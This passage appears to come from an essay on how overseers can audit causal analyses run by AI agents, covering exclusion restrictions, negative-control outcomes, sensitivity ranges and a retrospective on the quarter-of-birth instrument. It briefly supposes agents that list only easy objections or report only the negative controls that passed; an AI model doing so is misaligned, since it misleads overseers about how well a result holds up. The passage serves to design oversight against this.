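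An assumption fixed in advance can still be false, and running many analyses doesn't solve this because they may all depend on the same source of variation. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had agents run sets of alternative analyses for ten published studies. Some conclusions became stronger, while others were hard to sustain or depended on choices about measurement, specification or inference. If an instrument affected the outcome directly, the resulting bias could remain under all of those choices.

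An experiment in materials science shows how compulsory checks can miss the decisive error. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) required eight of sixteen agents to pass certain checks. All eight recomputed their headline numbers from saved inputs, but only one of the other eight did. However, the checks did not cover the stage where the decisive error arose.

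### Bringing in outside facts

To test an exclusion claim, an auditor needs information that the original analysis did not use. The auditor can list every route by which the instrument could affect the outcome without going through the treatment, and cite a source for each. If the instrument is proximity to a college, the list might include better local jobs, better schools and richer neighbours, each with an estimate of how much it raises pay. The overseer can check that the sources exist and support the figures. The figures can also be used to choose the range for γ in a sensitivity analysis.

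The agent that proposed the instrument should not be the only one to write this list, because that agent may include only objections that are easy to answer. Even a thorough list covers only routes that someone has thought of, and a route may lack published evidence because nobody has studied it.

Auditors can also check the institutional facts in the argument. The claim that a college's location is as good as random can't be confirmed directly, but it usually rests on statements that can be checked, such as who chose the site and when. Agents with web search are well suited to these checks, and one false statement can be enough to reject a proposal. If all the statements are true, the overseer still has to judge whether they make the assumption plausible.

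Negative-control outcomes come closest to testing the assumption itself. A negative-control outcome is one that the treatment could not have affected but a suspected flaw would. In the college example, it could be the father's earnings when the boy was 14. The son's later schooling cannot have changed those earnings, but better local jobs would have raised them, and so would a tendency for richer families to live near colleges. If fathers near a college earned more, one of those explanations would become much more likely.

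Small flaws are still hard to find this way. With 40,000 families and the same spread of earnings as before, the test would detect a 1% gap in fathers' earnings only about half the time. A direct effect of just 0.4% would make the instrument no better than ordinary regression, and the analyst would need about 490,000 families to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. The fathers' gap is also only a rough guide to γ, since college towns may affect fathers' and sons' earnings differently.

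An agent that runs dozens of negative controls can report only the ones that passed, so the overseer should choose the controls before anyone sees the results. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues more generally that in fields where results are hard to verify, a hypothesis is really tested by experiments, controls and replications designed to challenge it, not by more analysis.

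A similar check can test the agent instead of the instrument. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues) proposes altering the data in reasonable ways to see whether an agent can distinguish signal from noise. An agent that reports a strong effect after someone has shuffled the treatment is unreliable. An agent that passes this check may still choose an invalid instrument, because an instrument's direct effect on the outcome is a real pattern in the data.

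### Would an audit have caught quarter of birth?

The quarter-of-birth study allows a rough comparison of these practices because later work revealed what was wrong with it. The main objection to independence is that birth quarter is related to family background. The table lists what each practice could have shown an overseer about this objection in 1991.

| Practice | What it could have shown in 1991 |
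|---|---|
| Full log of proposals | Whether Angrist and Krueger had tried other instruments, but nothing about families |
| Assumptions fixed in advance | Whether they added the extra instruments after seeing results, but nothing about families |
| Rival channels with sources | The right concern, with Lam and Miron's evidence apparently answering it |
| Institutional facts | That the school entry and leaving rules were real, which supports the first stage only |
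| Separate critic | Probably the same concern, with the same answer |
| Negative-control outcome | Lower family incomes among young children born in the first quarter |

Only the negative control would have pointed clearly to the flaw. The 1980 census already contained the 2.4% income gap that Bound and colleagues later reported. But the choice of control mattered, because Angrist and Krueger had run a similar check using college graduates and found nothing significant.
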